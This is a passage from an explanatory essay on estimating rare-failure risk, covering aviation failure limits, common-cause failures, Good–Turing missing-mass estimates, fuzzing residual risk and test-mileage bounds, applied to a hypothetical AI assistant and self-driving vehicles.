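A regulator can also start with an acceptable total and divide it among the failure modes. This is how civil aviation got its best-known safety figure, which limits each catastrophic failure condition to one occurrence per billion flight hours. A failure condition is a dangerous state caused by one or more failures, and it is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

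EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, part of the European regulator's rules and guidance for large aircraft, uses past accident rates to derive a limit on serious accidents from system failures. Historically, operational and airframe-related causes led to a serious accident about once per million flight hours. About 10% of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems. New designs should do no worse, so all system failures together should cause at most one serious accident per 10 million flight hours.

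Nobody could tell whether a design met this target without analysing all its systems together numerically. The regulators therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" in EASA's word, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing the target of one in 10 million equally among them gives each a limit of one in a billion.

FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US regulator, traces these figures to the British certification of Concorde. The 1960s Concorde standard limited the combined probability of all catastrophic conditions to one in 10 million hours and set no figure for each one. British officials found analysing every hazard against the combined limit onerous and somewhat impractical, so they assumed there were at most 100 conditions and divided the limit equally among them. The resulting limit of one in a billion hours for each condition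 is a convenient substitute for a limit on the sum.

The substitute works only if the assumed number of conditions is about right. An aircraft with 500 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have five times the intended total risk. Individual conditions can also slightly exceed the limit, because the FAA may accept a calculated probability of up to three in a billion as "on the order of" one in a billion. But many conditions may be far below their limits, which leaves room for others.

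The FAA doesn't rely on the figures alone. It states that they are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting them is not enough if experience shows that the failure can occur. Designers must also ensure that no single failure leads to catastrophe, and very unlikely failures are normally not exempt. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because safety in service has remained acceptable. That record supports the combination of numbers and design rules, but we can't infer much from it about whether 100 was a good guess.

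One aviation rule limits a sum directly. Some catastrophes require two failures, one of which can stay hidden for several flights. For each visible failure, EASA requires designers to add up the probabilities of all the hidden failures that would make it catastrophic and keep the total at or below one in 1,000.

Dividing by 100, as aviation does, would let the assistant cause far more incidents than its operator accepts. Suppose the operator accepts a total of 100 incidents a month, assumes there are 100 failure modes, and allows each mode one incident a month. The five common modes exceed this limit, but all 2,000 rare modes pass because each averages half an incident a month. Even after the operator fixes the common modes, the rare ones cause 1,000 incidents a month, ten times the accepted total. Dividing the total equally among all 2,005 modes would have allowed each about one incident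 every 20 months.

### When failures are connected

The expected number of failures from each mode can be added together even when the failures are connected. But connections change the chance of seeing at least one failure and the chance of seeing several together.

| How the failures are connected | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0% | 2% |
| They are independent | 0.01% | 1.99% |
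| They always coincide | 1% | 1% |

In every row, the two percentages add up to 2%, so any increase in the chance that both safeguards fail comes with an equal decrease in the chance that at least one fails. With more than two failures, the chance of at least one still lies between the largest single probability and the sum of the probabilities. The chance that all of them happen cannot exceed the smallest single probability.

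If two safeguards each have a 1% chance of failing, and either failure would cause harm by itself, it is fairly safe to assume the failures are independent. That assumption gives a total risk of 1.99%, and the true figure is between 1% and 2%. But if harm requires both safeguards to fail, the same assumption can understate the risk by a factor of 100.

The wrong-dose example assumed that the nurse misses one error in 20 whether or not the checking program flags it. But a nurse who trusts the program may look less carefully at doses it has passed. If she catches every error the program flags but misses half of those it passes, she still misses one error in 20 overall, but harmful doses rise from 0.5 to 5 a month.

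Each probability in an event tree has to be conditional on what has already happened along the path. NASA gives the example of an explosion caused by a leak of hydrazine, a rocket fuel. The analyst needs the probability of a leak, the probability that a leak is large enough to explode, and the probability that a leak that large ignites.

Failures that come in bursts may also be harder to handle. A hospital or an emergency service could probably cope much better with about 100 incidents every month than with 12,000 at once every ten years, though both average 100 a month.

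### Copies that fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes several components fail at about the same time. NASA's examples include a design flaw in several engines, check valves installed backwards, and a harsh environment that damages many parts.

Suppose a system fails only if three identical components all fail, and each has a failure probability of one in 1,000. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. But if 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three, NASA calculates that the chance rises to one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as high. Even if only 0.1% of failures had a common cause, the chance would be 1,000 times the figure for independent failures.

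The most common way to model this is the beta-factor model, in which β is the fraction of a component's failure rate that comes from causes shared by all the components. If each component fails with probability p, the chance that all n fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

The first term doesn't depend on n, so extra components soon stop helping. With β at 1% and p at one in 1,000, adding a second component makes total failure about 90 times less likely. A third component reduces the remaining probability by only about 9%, and a fourth has almost no effect.

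Under the FAA's guidance for aircraft, a set of failures counts as a single failure unless the designer can show that they are independent, and a single failure must not be catastrophic. Engineers look for shared causes in equipment installed close together, in outside events such as fire or lightning, and in errors of design, manufacture or maintenance.

Copies of one AI model are an extreme case. Pumps of the same design differ slightly in manufacture and wear, but copies of a model have the same learned parameters and so the same weaknesses. Suppose a company uses a second copy of its assistant to check the first. Each copy gets 1% of a certain kind of question wrong, and 60% of those errors come from a shared weakness. Both copies are then wrong about 0.6% of the time, 60 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The copies may still answer some questions differently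 if their instructions or random choices differ. The company can measure how much their errors overlap by testing how many of the first copy's errors the second one accepts. A different model might be a better checker, but it may also share weaknesses if its developers trained it on similar data.

The same applies to a fleet of vehicles that run identical software. If an update makes them misread a new type of road sign, every vehicle that encounters the sign may fail on the same day, before engineers can respond. The expected number of failures per mile doesn't show that failures can cluster in this way. Touzet and colleagues say that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to leave out dependence between events.

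### Why adding medians understates the total

So far the probabilities have been exact, but analysts have only rough estimates for most rare failures. They often describe the uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. According to NASA, fault tree analysts use this distribution more often than any other, and it is one of the best fits to observed variations in data.

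An analyst can specify a lognormal distribution by its median, which the true rate is equally likely to be above or below, and its error factor, which is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. With an error factor of 10, there is a 5% chance that the rate is more than ten times the median and a 5% chance that it is less than a tenth of it.

The mean of this distribution is well above its median. A rate ten times lower than the median reduces the expected number of failures by 0.9 times the median, whereas a rate ten times higher increases it by nine times the median. The exact relationship is

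mean = median × e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645.

| Error factor | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 50 |

The expected number of failures is the sum of the means for each failure mode, so adding the medians gives a total that is too low. Suppose the rates of the assistant's 2,000 rare failure modes are uncertain, each with a median of one in 200 million conversations and an error factor of 10. The medians add up to 1,000 incidents a month, but the expected number is about 2,660. If the errors in the 2,000 estimates are independent, they largely cancel, so the true total will probably be within about 300 of 2,660 and is almost certain to be more than twice the sum of the medians.

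The errors may also be connected, for example because one expert made all the estimates and was too optimistic throughout. If every estimate is wrong by the same factor, the total has a median of 1,000, a mean of 2,660 and a 5% chance of exceeding 10,000. The mean hasn't changed, but the range is far wider. Analysts usually calculate such ranges by running a simulation that draws a value for every rate, works out the total, and repeats this thousands of times. NASA advises them to draw one shared value for similar components whose estimates come from the same data.

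Adding the 95th percentiles instead is a poor way to be cautious. It gives 10,000 incidents a month, almost four times the expected number, and if the errors are independent, the true total will almost certainly be far lower.

Using medians also distorts screening. The 2,000 rare modes each have a median rate of one in 200 million, which is below the earlier cut-off of one in 100 million, so an assessor who screens by medians drops them all. Screening by means would keep them, because the mean rate is about one in 75 million. The rarest failures tend to have the largest error factors, because they leave the fewest records, so medians understate their rates most.

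The main weakness of the mean is that it depends heavily on the upper end of the distribution, where evidence is usually weakest. With an error factor of 100, most of the expected risk comes from the small chance that the rate is far above the median. In such cases, an assessor should report the range alongside the mean and try to narrow that range by testing.

### Kodiak's driverless trucks

The driverless-truck company Kodiak says it uses PRA to estimate how often its trucks will have collisions of different severities. For each driving scenario, it estimates how often a truck encounters it, how likely a collision is when it does, and how severe that collision would be. It then compares the resulting collision rates with those of human drivers in similar conditions. This is the company's own account, given in Smith's *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns*, part of which Robotics and Automation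 News republished in June 2026.

With invented figures, if a truck meets a stalled vehicle once every 10,000 miles and hits one in 10,000 of them, this scenario adds one collision per 100 million miles. The total for the listed scenarios is the sum of their collision rates.

Smith writes that a lack of evidence counts against the truck. Adding mean collision rates can have this effect without a special rule. Suppose two scenarios have the same median collision rate, but Kodiak has tested one thoroughly and the other hardly at all. If their error factors are 3 and 30, the poorly tested scenario adds almost seven times as much to the total. More testing could reduce that scenario's contribution even if its median stayed the same.

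Kodiak built a tool called BreakPoint to find new failure modes. It runs the driving software in simulation, adds realistic errors to the software's internal signals, and searches for errors that lead to a collision. Kodiak then estimates the risk of each failure mode it finds and includes it in the PRA. In one case, BreakPoint took minutes to find that the truck's perception system could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles on the industrial routes where Kodiak operates. Smith estimates that this situation would have taken tens of thousands of miles of real driving to occur once.

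That is a useful saving, but a situation that occurs every few tens of thousands of miles is common compared with the surprises in Koopman's examples, each of which occurred at most once in 100 million miles. The case therefore shows that the tool can find failures sooner, but not how well it finds very rare ones. To get a failure rate from a simulated collision, someone must also estimate how often the same signal error happens on real roads. Smith does not give the collision rates that Kodiak has calculated or explain how the company treats a fault that could affect many scenarios at once, such as a misjudged speed.

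## How can failures that no test has shown be estimated?

A test on real use can reveal failure modes that a probabilistic risk assessment left out, but it will miss others. The failures it finds are a clue to how much it missed. As with Koopman's two cars, if hardly any failures repeat, many kinds of failure probably remain undiscovered.

The missing mass is the combined probability, per conversation, of all the failure modes that a test has not shown. A simple formula estimates it:

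missing mass ≈ singletons / conversations tested,

where a singleton is a failure mode that appeared exactly once in the test.

Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter in the software-testing textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, traces it to Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who worked on breaking the German navy's Enigma ciphers in the Second World War. Good published the method in 1953. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) describes his paper as a report on his collaboration with Turing.

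### Why singletons measure what is missing

Suppose a failure mode has probability p per conversation, and a tester samples n conversations independently. Any one of the n conversations could show the mode while the other n − 1 do not, so the chance of seeing it exactly once is n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives the mode's average contribution to the Good–Turing estimate, p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

Now suppose the tester had stopped one conversation earlier. The mode adds p to the missing mass if it has not appeared by then, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Its average contribution to the missing mass is therefore also p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding up all the modes gives an identity that Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, call the source of the estimator's properties:

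E[singletons / n] = E[missing mass after n − 1 conversations].

The mismatch of one conversation makes the estimate too high on average, by at most 1/n. The derivation holds for any number of modes, however their probabilities are distributed.

Mossel and Ohannessian also give a more intuitive interpretation. If we remove each conversation from the sample in turn, only those containing singletons will show a failure mode that the remaining conversations don't. The share of such conversations is a natural guess at the chance that the next conversation will show a new failure mode.

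### Applying it to the assistant

In a test of a million conversations drawn from the assistant's real use, each of the five common modes would appear once on average and has a 37% chance of appearing exactly once, so together they would yield about 1.8 singletons. The 2,000 rare modes would yield about 10 more. Dividing the total of 11.8 by a million gives an estimated combined rate for the unseen modes of about 1.2 in 100,000 conversations, or about 1,180 incidents a month.

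Because we invented the example, we can check this estimate against the true rates. On average, the test misses 1.8 of the common modes and 1,990 of the rare ones, and their rates do add up to 1,180 incidents a month. Fixing every mode that the test found would prevent only about 320 of the 1,500 monthly incidents, or about a fifth. Nearly all of that reduction would come from fixing the three or so common modes. Fixing the ten rare modes would prevent only about five incidents a month in total.

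Counting all 15 or so failures in the test already gives an estimate of the total failure rate. The Good–Turing estimate divides that total between modes seen in the test and modes not yet seen. The division matters for predicting how much risk will remain after repairs, and for judging how much risk is missing from a list of failure modes drawn from the test.

### Why the number of missing modes is harder to estimate

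The tester may also want to know how many failure modes remain. The usual method comes from the statistician Anne Chao, who published it in 1984 for counting species. It uses doubletons, the modes that appeared exactly twice. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, recommends it to software testers:

unseen modes ≈ singletons² / (2 × doubletons).

To see where Chao's formula comes from, suppose every mode is equally frequent and appears λ times in the test on average. The chances that a mode appears zero, one or two times are about e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. The number of singletons is therefore λ times the number of unseen modes, and twice the number of doubletons is λ times the number of singletons. Eliminating λ from these two relations gives the formula.

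If some modes are more frequent than others, the formula underestimates the number of unseen modes. This is because the modes seen exactly twice are then mainly the more frequent ones, while the unseen modes are mainly the less frequent ones. Chao's estimate is therefore a lower bound, apart from sampling error.

In the assistant's case, the bound is very weak. The test yields 0.94 doubletons on average, nearly all from common modes. With 11.8 singletons, the formula gives about 74 unseen modes, but the true number is about 1,990. Roughly a third of such tests would yield no doubletons. In that case, Böhme's version of the formula uses singletons × (singletons − 1) / 2, which gives 66 for a test with 12 singletons.

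A better formula wouldn't solve this. Suppose the assistant had 20,000 rare modes instead of 2,000, each ten times less frequent. A million test conversations would still produce about 15 failures and 12 singletons. The missing mass would be almost the same, but there would be ten times as many unseen modes. The tester can't distinguish the two assistants from this test, but doesn't need to if the aim is to predict incidents.

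### How far off can the estimate be?

Mathematicians have proved limits on the error that hold for any set of failure modes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states one, derived from work by McAllester and Ortiz. With probability at least 1 − γ, the gap between the Good–Turing estimate and the true missing mass is at most

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n).

For a million conversations and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.005. That would be a good guarantee if the missing mass were 20%, but it is about 430 times the assistant's estimate of 1.2 in 100,000. The guarantee is consistent with anything from no incidents a month to half a million. Because the margin shrinks only with the square root of n, reducing it to 1.2 in 100,000 would take about 185 billion conversations, enough for each rare mode to have appeared more than 900 times.

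Treating the number of singletons as a Poisson count, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events, gives a more useful range. If a test produces 12 singletons, the 95% interval for the expected number is 6.2 to 21, which corresponds to 620 to 2,100 incidents a month from unseen modes. The interval is slightly too narrow because the missing mass also varies from one test to another, but in this example this variation adds less than a tenth to the typical error. A test of 10 million conversations would produce about 95 singletons, with a margin of about 20% either way.

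A test can also end with no singletons, and the estimate is then zero, which is too optimistic. Lee and Böhme, who work on software testing, replace a singleton count of zero with one.

Better estimators can't reduce this uncertainty much. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024), for example, proposes one designed to minimise bias, the average error over many tests. For the assistant, the bias of the Good–Turing estimate is already less than a millionth of the estimate. Almost all the error comes from chance, because the test produces only a dozen singletons.

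#### A limit on every estimator

Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no estimator can get within a small percentage of the missing mass for every possible distribution, however large the sample. Their proof uses pairs of distributions that can produce the same sample but whose missing masses then differ by a factor of 1.4, so any estimator must be wrong about at least one of them.

These distributions have very light tails, in which each category is roughly half as likely as the one before. The expected number of singletons stays at about 1.4 however many samples the tester takes, so the Good–Turing estimate's percentage error doesn't shrink toward zero. Under a power law, the number of singletons keeps growing with the sample, and Ohannessian and Dahleh had already shown that the estimate becomes accurate in percentage terms. Mossel and Ohannessian conclude that predicting rare events without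 further assumptions requires a heavy tail, by which they mean any power law, including steep ones in which rare items hold little of the total probability.

This is fairly good news for estimating total risk, since the method works best when unseen failures matter most. The theorem is also milder than it sounds. It guarantees only that the error will exceed one part in 10,000 with probability above one in 10,000, although no serious attempt was made to find the largest values for which it holds.

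#### Rare failures that are also severe

The same derivation works if the tester weights each failure mode by its harm. The tester adds up the harm done by the singletons and divides by n, which on average gives the expected harm per conversation from unseen modes.

The estimate fails in practice when severity has a heavy tail. Suppose again that one of the assistant's rare modes does 10,000 times as much harm as the others and so adds about 5,000 units of harm a month. A test of a million conversations has only a 0.5% chance of triggering it. In 99.5% of tests, the mode doesn't appear and the estimate is around 1,180 units a month. When it appears, the estimate jumps to about a million. The average over many tests is correct, but the company runs only one test, and its estimate will be far too low or far too high.

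### Predicting what a larger sample will show

A related question is how many new failure modes would turn up if the test continued. It goes back to the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya in the early 1940s. He caught 118 species exactly once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, recount how he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. The answer comes from adding and subtracting the counts in turn:

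118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75.

In 1956, Good and Toulmin extended this to samples of other sizes. If the new sample is t times as large as the old one, and Φᵢ is the number of species that appeared i times in the old one, they estimated the number of new species as

tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − …

The formula works well when t is at most 1, meaning that the total sample at most doubles. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) considers samples in which several species can turn up together. Even then, the formula's worst-case error is within a factor of two of the best possible when t is at most 1.

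When the extra trapping lasts longer than the original trapping, t is greater than 1 and its powers dominate the estimate. For four more years of trapping, t is 2, and Corbet's table gives an estimate of 8,388 new species. Without the last number in the table, the six species he caught 15 times, the estimate would be minus 188,220.

In 1976, Efron and Thisted found a way to shrink the later terms. It often worked in practice, but nobody could prove how accurate it was. Orlitsky and colleagues later proved how accurate this method and an improved version are. Such methods can predict the number of new species in a further sample up to about log n times as large as the original, where n is the original sample's size, apart from a constant factor. They also proved that no method can do fundamentally better.

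The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, but one month of the assistant's use is 100 times as large as the test, so the test is too small to predict how many different failure modes will appear in a month. A test of a billion conversations would raise the logarithm only to about 21, but a month's use would then be smaller than the test.

This limit doesn't apply to the estimate of 1,180 incidents a month. That estimate is a rate multiplied by exposure, so it is the same whether a few failure modes or many cause the incidents.

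### What the estimate assumes

The Good–Turing estimate needs conversations drawn at random from real use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) includes among the minimum requirements of a safety evaluation that test inputs represent those the system will meet in deployment. If a tenth of the assistant's users write in languages that the test leaves out, failures specific to those languages can't appear even as singletons. Singletons from prompts that testers write to provoke failures can be used to estimate what more such prompts would reveal, but ordinary users may hardly ever write prompts like these.

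The conversations must also be independent. If the sample includes one user's entire history and that user asked the same unusual question 20 times, a mode that should have been a singleton appears 20 times and isn't counted as one. Drawing one conversation from each of many users avoids most of this problem.

The estimate holds only if the operational profile and the system stay the same after the test. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) studies AI systems that generate ideas, check them, and retrain on the ones that pass. Each round of retraining changes what the system generates. The paper shows that a Good–Turing estimate from one batch describes only what that batch missed under the current version, not how much remains undiscovered overall. The estimate for an assistant also applies only to the tested version and the people who were using it. Even the forecast of 1,180 incidents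 after repairs assumes that the repairs introduce no new failure modes, and Adams's findings at IBM give reason to doubt that.

The estimate also depends on testers recognising failures. Böhme points out that statistical guarantees from software testing cover only the kinds of error that the test can detect. If graders catch a random half of the assistant's failures, a million conversations yield about 6.5 recognised singletons. This gives an estimate of 650 incidents a month, but the modes that the graders have not recognised actually cause about 1,300. If the graders never notice a certain kind of failure, such as a plausible but false citation, the estimate leaves it out entirely.

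False alarms raise the estimate. A grader that wrongly flags one conversation in 100,000 adds ten false failures to a test of a million. These probably all look different, so they nearly double the number of singletons. But they are easy to check, because someone only has to read about 22 conversations.

Even if the graders make no mistakes, the result depends on what they count as a failure. Kaur notes that, for harmful outputs in general, a stricter judge that also flags borderline answers measures a higher rate for the same model.

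### What counts as one failure mode?

The number of singletons depends on which failures are counted as the same mode. The table compares several grouping rules on the same million conversations and the same 15 failures.

| Rule for grouping failures | Singletons, on average | Estimated incidents a month from unseen modes |
|---|---|---|
| All failures are one mode | 0 | 0 |
| The rare modes form 20 families of 100 | 7.9 | 790 |
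| The original 2,005 modes | 11.8 | 1,180 |
| Each common mode splits into 200 variants | 14.9 | 1,490 |
| Every failure is a mode of its own | 15 | 1,500 |

Each of these estimates gives the correct average for its own definition of a mode. If all failures count as a single mode, the test has left no modes unseen, but if each failure counts as its own mode, every future failure will be a new one.

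The best rule for counting modes depends on what the assessor wants to know. To predict the risk that remains after repairs, two failures should count as one mode if the same repair would prevent both. The right forecast is 790 if fixing one member of a family fixes the whole family, and 1,180 if each fix removes only one of the original modes. Engineers often can't tell which is true until they try a repair, so it may be more honest to report both numbers.

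Assessors should write the rule down before they look at the failures. Merging two singletons into one mode lowers the singleton count by two, so someone who wants a reassuring result could get one with a few merges that each seem reasonable. With only about 15 failures, two people can sort them independently and compare their results.

### Software testing as species discovery

Software testers have applied these methods more than anyone else in safety work. They use fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A fuzzer may run for weeks without finding an error, leaving the tester with no failures to count.

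Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, addressed this by counting behaviours instead of failures. He compared each input to an animal caught by an ecologist, and the program's behaviour on that input, such as the path it takes through the code, to the animal's species. If the first input to expose an error would count as a new species, the chance that the next input exposes an error can't be higher than the chance that it shows any new species. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance of a new species, so testers get an estimated upper limit on the risk even when they have seen no failures.

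The same idea could work for an assistant, but the limit might be too loose to be useful. If testers sorted a million conversations into kinds and 3,000 kinds appeared exactly once, the chance that the next conversation was of a new kind would be about 0.3%. Most new kinds would be harmless, so the actual failure rate could be thousands of times lower. The limit would also not cover failures within familiar kinds of conversation unless testers counted those failures as new kinds.

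Böhme tested the approach on six security-critical programs, with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. The estimates had fairly low bias and high precision, and they improved as the fuzzer ran longer. He called the study preliminary.

#### Tests that learn from their results

The fuzzer in that study saves inputs that reach new parts of the program and builds later inputs from them. Its chance of hitting any particular error therefore rises as it runs, but the estimate assumes that this chance stays fixed. Böhme had acknowledged this problem, known as adaptive bias. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later found that the standard estimators "systematically and substantially" underestimate the risk for such fuzzers. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough might need to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer.

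Automated searches for failures in AI models often work in a similar way, building new prompts from earlier ones that nearly caused a failure. The singletons from such a search are therefore not a sound basis for a Good–Turing estimate. A company can use the search to find failures and a separate random sample of real conversations to estimate the missing mass.

#### Discoveries that come in groups

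In fuzzing without feedback, the estimate is instead too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, explain that a single input can reach a new region of a program and produce hundreds of singletons at once. In their illustration, the 100th input raises the number of singletons from 4 to 1,021. Dividing 1,021 by the 100 inputs gives an estimated probability of more than 10, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

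Their remedy is to count the inputs that contain at least one singleton, instead of counting the singletons. In one 24-hour run on Freetype2, a library for displaying fonts, the 425 singletons came from only 59 inputs. The fuzzer then ran an equal number of new inputs, and 58 of them reached new code. The plain Good–Turing estimate was about seven times too high, and the corrected one was almost exactly right. Across eight programs, the corrected estimate's median error was one-fifth that of the plain estimate.

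It was much less accurate as an estimate of the chance of finding a bug, because most new code contains none. On four programs with known bugs, its average error ranged from about 39 to 348 times the true risk, and the errors were even larger without the correction. For fuzzers that learn, one existing method gave estimates typically thousands of times too low, while Lee and Böhme's version gave estimates typically about 30 times too high.

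Several new failure modes can also appear in one long conversation with an assistant. The tester should count that conversation once when estimating the chance that the next conversation will contain a new failure mode. Each singleton should still count separately when estimating the expected number of incidents, because several failures in one conversation are several incidents.

#### Counting the species that remain

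Estimating the total number of species has gone less well. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing estimators tend to underestimate how much of a program a fuzzer can reach. The researchers have published a plan to test a recent claim that these estimates become reliable once there are as many doubletons as singletons. Some of their tests will use artificial programs for which the right answer is known.

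The assistant's test, with 12 singletons and about one doubleton, is far from that point. Reaching it would take about 400 million test conversations, or four months of real use. Chao's formula would then give the correct number of unseen modes on average, but only because the example's rare modes all have the same rate.

### Blind-spot mass

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies the idea to the data used to train and test machine learning systems. It divides the situations a system may encounter into states and sets a minimum number of examples, τ. The blind-spot mass is the total probability of all states with fewer than τ examples in the data. When τ is 1, this is the ordinary missing mass.

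Their main result is that about 95% of real use falls in states with fewer than five examples, both for a wearable device that recognises its user's movements and for a set of hospital admissions. They take the match between such different fields as evidence that poor coverage of rare states is a general property of machine learning systems.

The evidence for this is weak, because the result depends on how finely Pal and colleagues divided the states. The wearable-device data consist of 1,674 short recordings, or windows, of 12 activities. They list counts for five activities, each with at least 122 windows, so none of the five would be a blind spot if an activity were a state. They reached 95% by also dividing the windows by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement. In a second movement dataset, with 1,533 windows from two people, they refined 14 states into 44 and then 78,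 and the blind-spot mass rose each time. The rise is what their theory predicts, as they say, but it also means that a fine enough division could give almost any system a figure near 100%.

The hospital data cover only 275 admissions, grouped by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code. With so many possible diagnoses and so few patients, most codes were bound to appear fewer than five times. The same would be true of a small sample from almost any hospital, no matter how much data a real medical system drew on.

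The calculation also uses plug-in frequencies instead of the Good–Turing estimate that the paper's title suggests. Pal and colleagues state that they computed all their results this way, which means that each state's probability is its share of the sample. The 95% for the hospital data is therefore the share of admissions whose code appeared one to four times, or 261 out of 275. A state that never appeared gets a probability of zero, so with τ at 1 the estimated missing probability is zero whatever the data.

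The Good–Turing method estimates the total probability of all states that appeared r times as (r + 1) times the number of states that appeared r + 1 times, divided by the sample size. The estimates for r from 0 to 4 add up to the share of the sample in states that appeared one to five times. For the hospital data, this would be between 95% and 100%, so the choice of method barely affects the headline figure. The choice matters far more for states that have never appeared, which the Good–Turing method was designed to handle.

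A system can also succeed in its blind spots. Pal and colleagues split a system's overall accuracy into its accuracy on well-covered states and its accuracy on blind ones. They call the result a ceiling on accuracy, but it is one only if testers know how badly the system does on the blind states. A model that generalises well could be right nearly every time in states with fewer than five examples. To turn a blind-spot mass of 95% into a failure rate, testers would have to sample from those states and count the failures.

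## What can testing show without a list of failure modes?

Counting failures in a random sample of real use also gives an upper limit on the total failure rate, with no need to sort them into modes. The simplest case is a test with no failures.

### The rule of three

When the failure probability p is small, the chance that n independent uses all succeed, (1 − p)ⁿ, is about e^(−np). This equals 5% when np is ln 20, or about 3. So if the failure rate were above 3/n, a test of n uses would show no failures less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures, and they call this shortcut the rule of three.

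If a test of a million conversations finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is three per million. The assistant handles 100 million conversations a month, so this result still allows up to 300 incidents a month. To bring the limit down to one incident a month, the tester would need 300 million conversations without a failure, as many as the assistant handles in three months.

The assistant in the running example would almost never pass the shorter test, because it averages 15 failures per million conversations. A test with failures still gives a limit, but a higher one than a test without any. The table is for a test of a million conversations.

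| Failures in the test | 95% upper limit, per million conversations | Incidents a month at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 470 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 630 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 1,050 |
| 15 | 23.1 | 2,310 |

With 15 failures, the limit is about one and a half times the true figure of 1,500, which is useful to a tester who has no list of modes. The method is much less useful for severe failures. If none of the 15 was catastrophic, the limit on catastrophic failures alone is again 300 a month, which is too high to be reassuring.

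### How far would a car have to drive?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

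They also asked how far the cars would have to drive if failures did occur.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the test is clean | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

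The estimate in the second row requires about 96 failures, because quadrupling the count only halves the percentage error. The test in the third row has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, detecting the difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show the cars were safe through test driving alone.

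A test can still show that a self-driving car matches the human death rate if one death occurs, but it takes more miles. In *The Insufficient Testing Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) used a human rate of one death per 85 million miles. To show that it matches that rate, a car must drive 255 million miles with no deaths, 403 million with one or 535 million with two.

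In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Chambers (2025) quotes an exchange about the assumed fleet of 100 cars from a mailing list for safety engineers. Derek Jones objected that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years instead of 400. Lorenzo Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place. That decision has to be made before 100,000 cars are on the road.

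I think both are right, but about different questions. Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles by 2020 and has driven far more since, so large fleets do eventually produce the evidence, but only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

### Ultra-high reliability

Aviation has a much stricter target than road traffic. Its limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion flight hours without such a failure to support.

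In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991; journal version 1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is ten billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, and one failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

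Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from how much the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. In an earlier experiment on six programs, it had fallen by a roughly constant factor with each bug removed. Butler and Finelli assumed that this would continue down to one failure per billion hours, that each program handled only one input a minute, and that testers could work 1,000 times faster than that. Finding the last bug that had to be removed would still take 19 to 66 years, depending on the program.

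The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. Suppose the system runs once a second and each version fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours, but if they don't, it could fail as often as about once in 100 hours. To rule that out, testers would have to show that two versions almost never fail together, and the probability of a joint failure is as small as the one they already couldn't measure.

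### How much depends on prior belief?

The rule of three ignores everything known about a system before the test. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian inference instead, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an observer who begins with a certain kind of complete ignorance, the chance that a system runs for a further time t after a clean test of length t₀ is

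t₀ / (t₀ + t).

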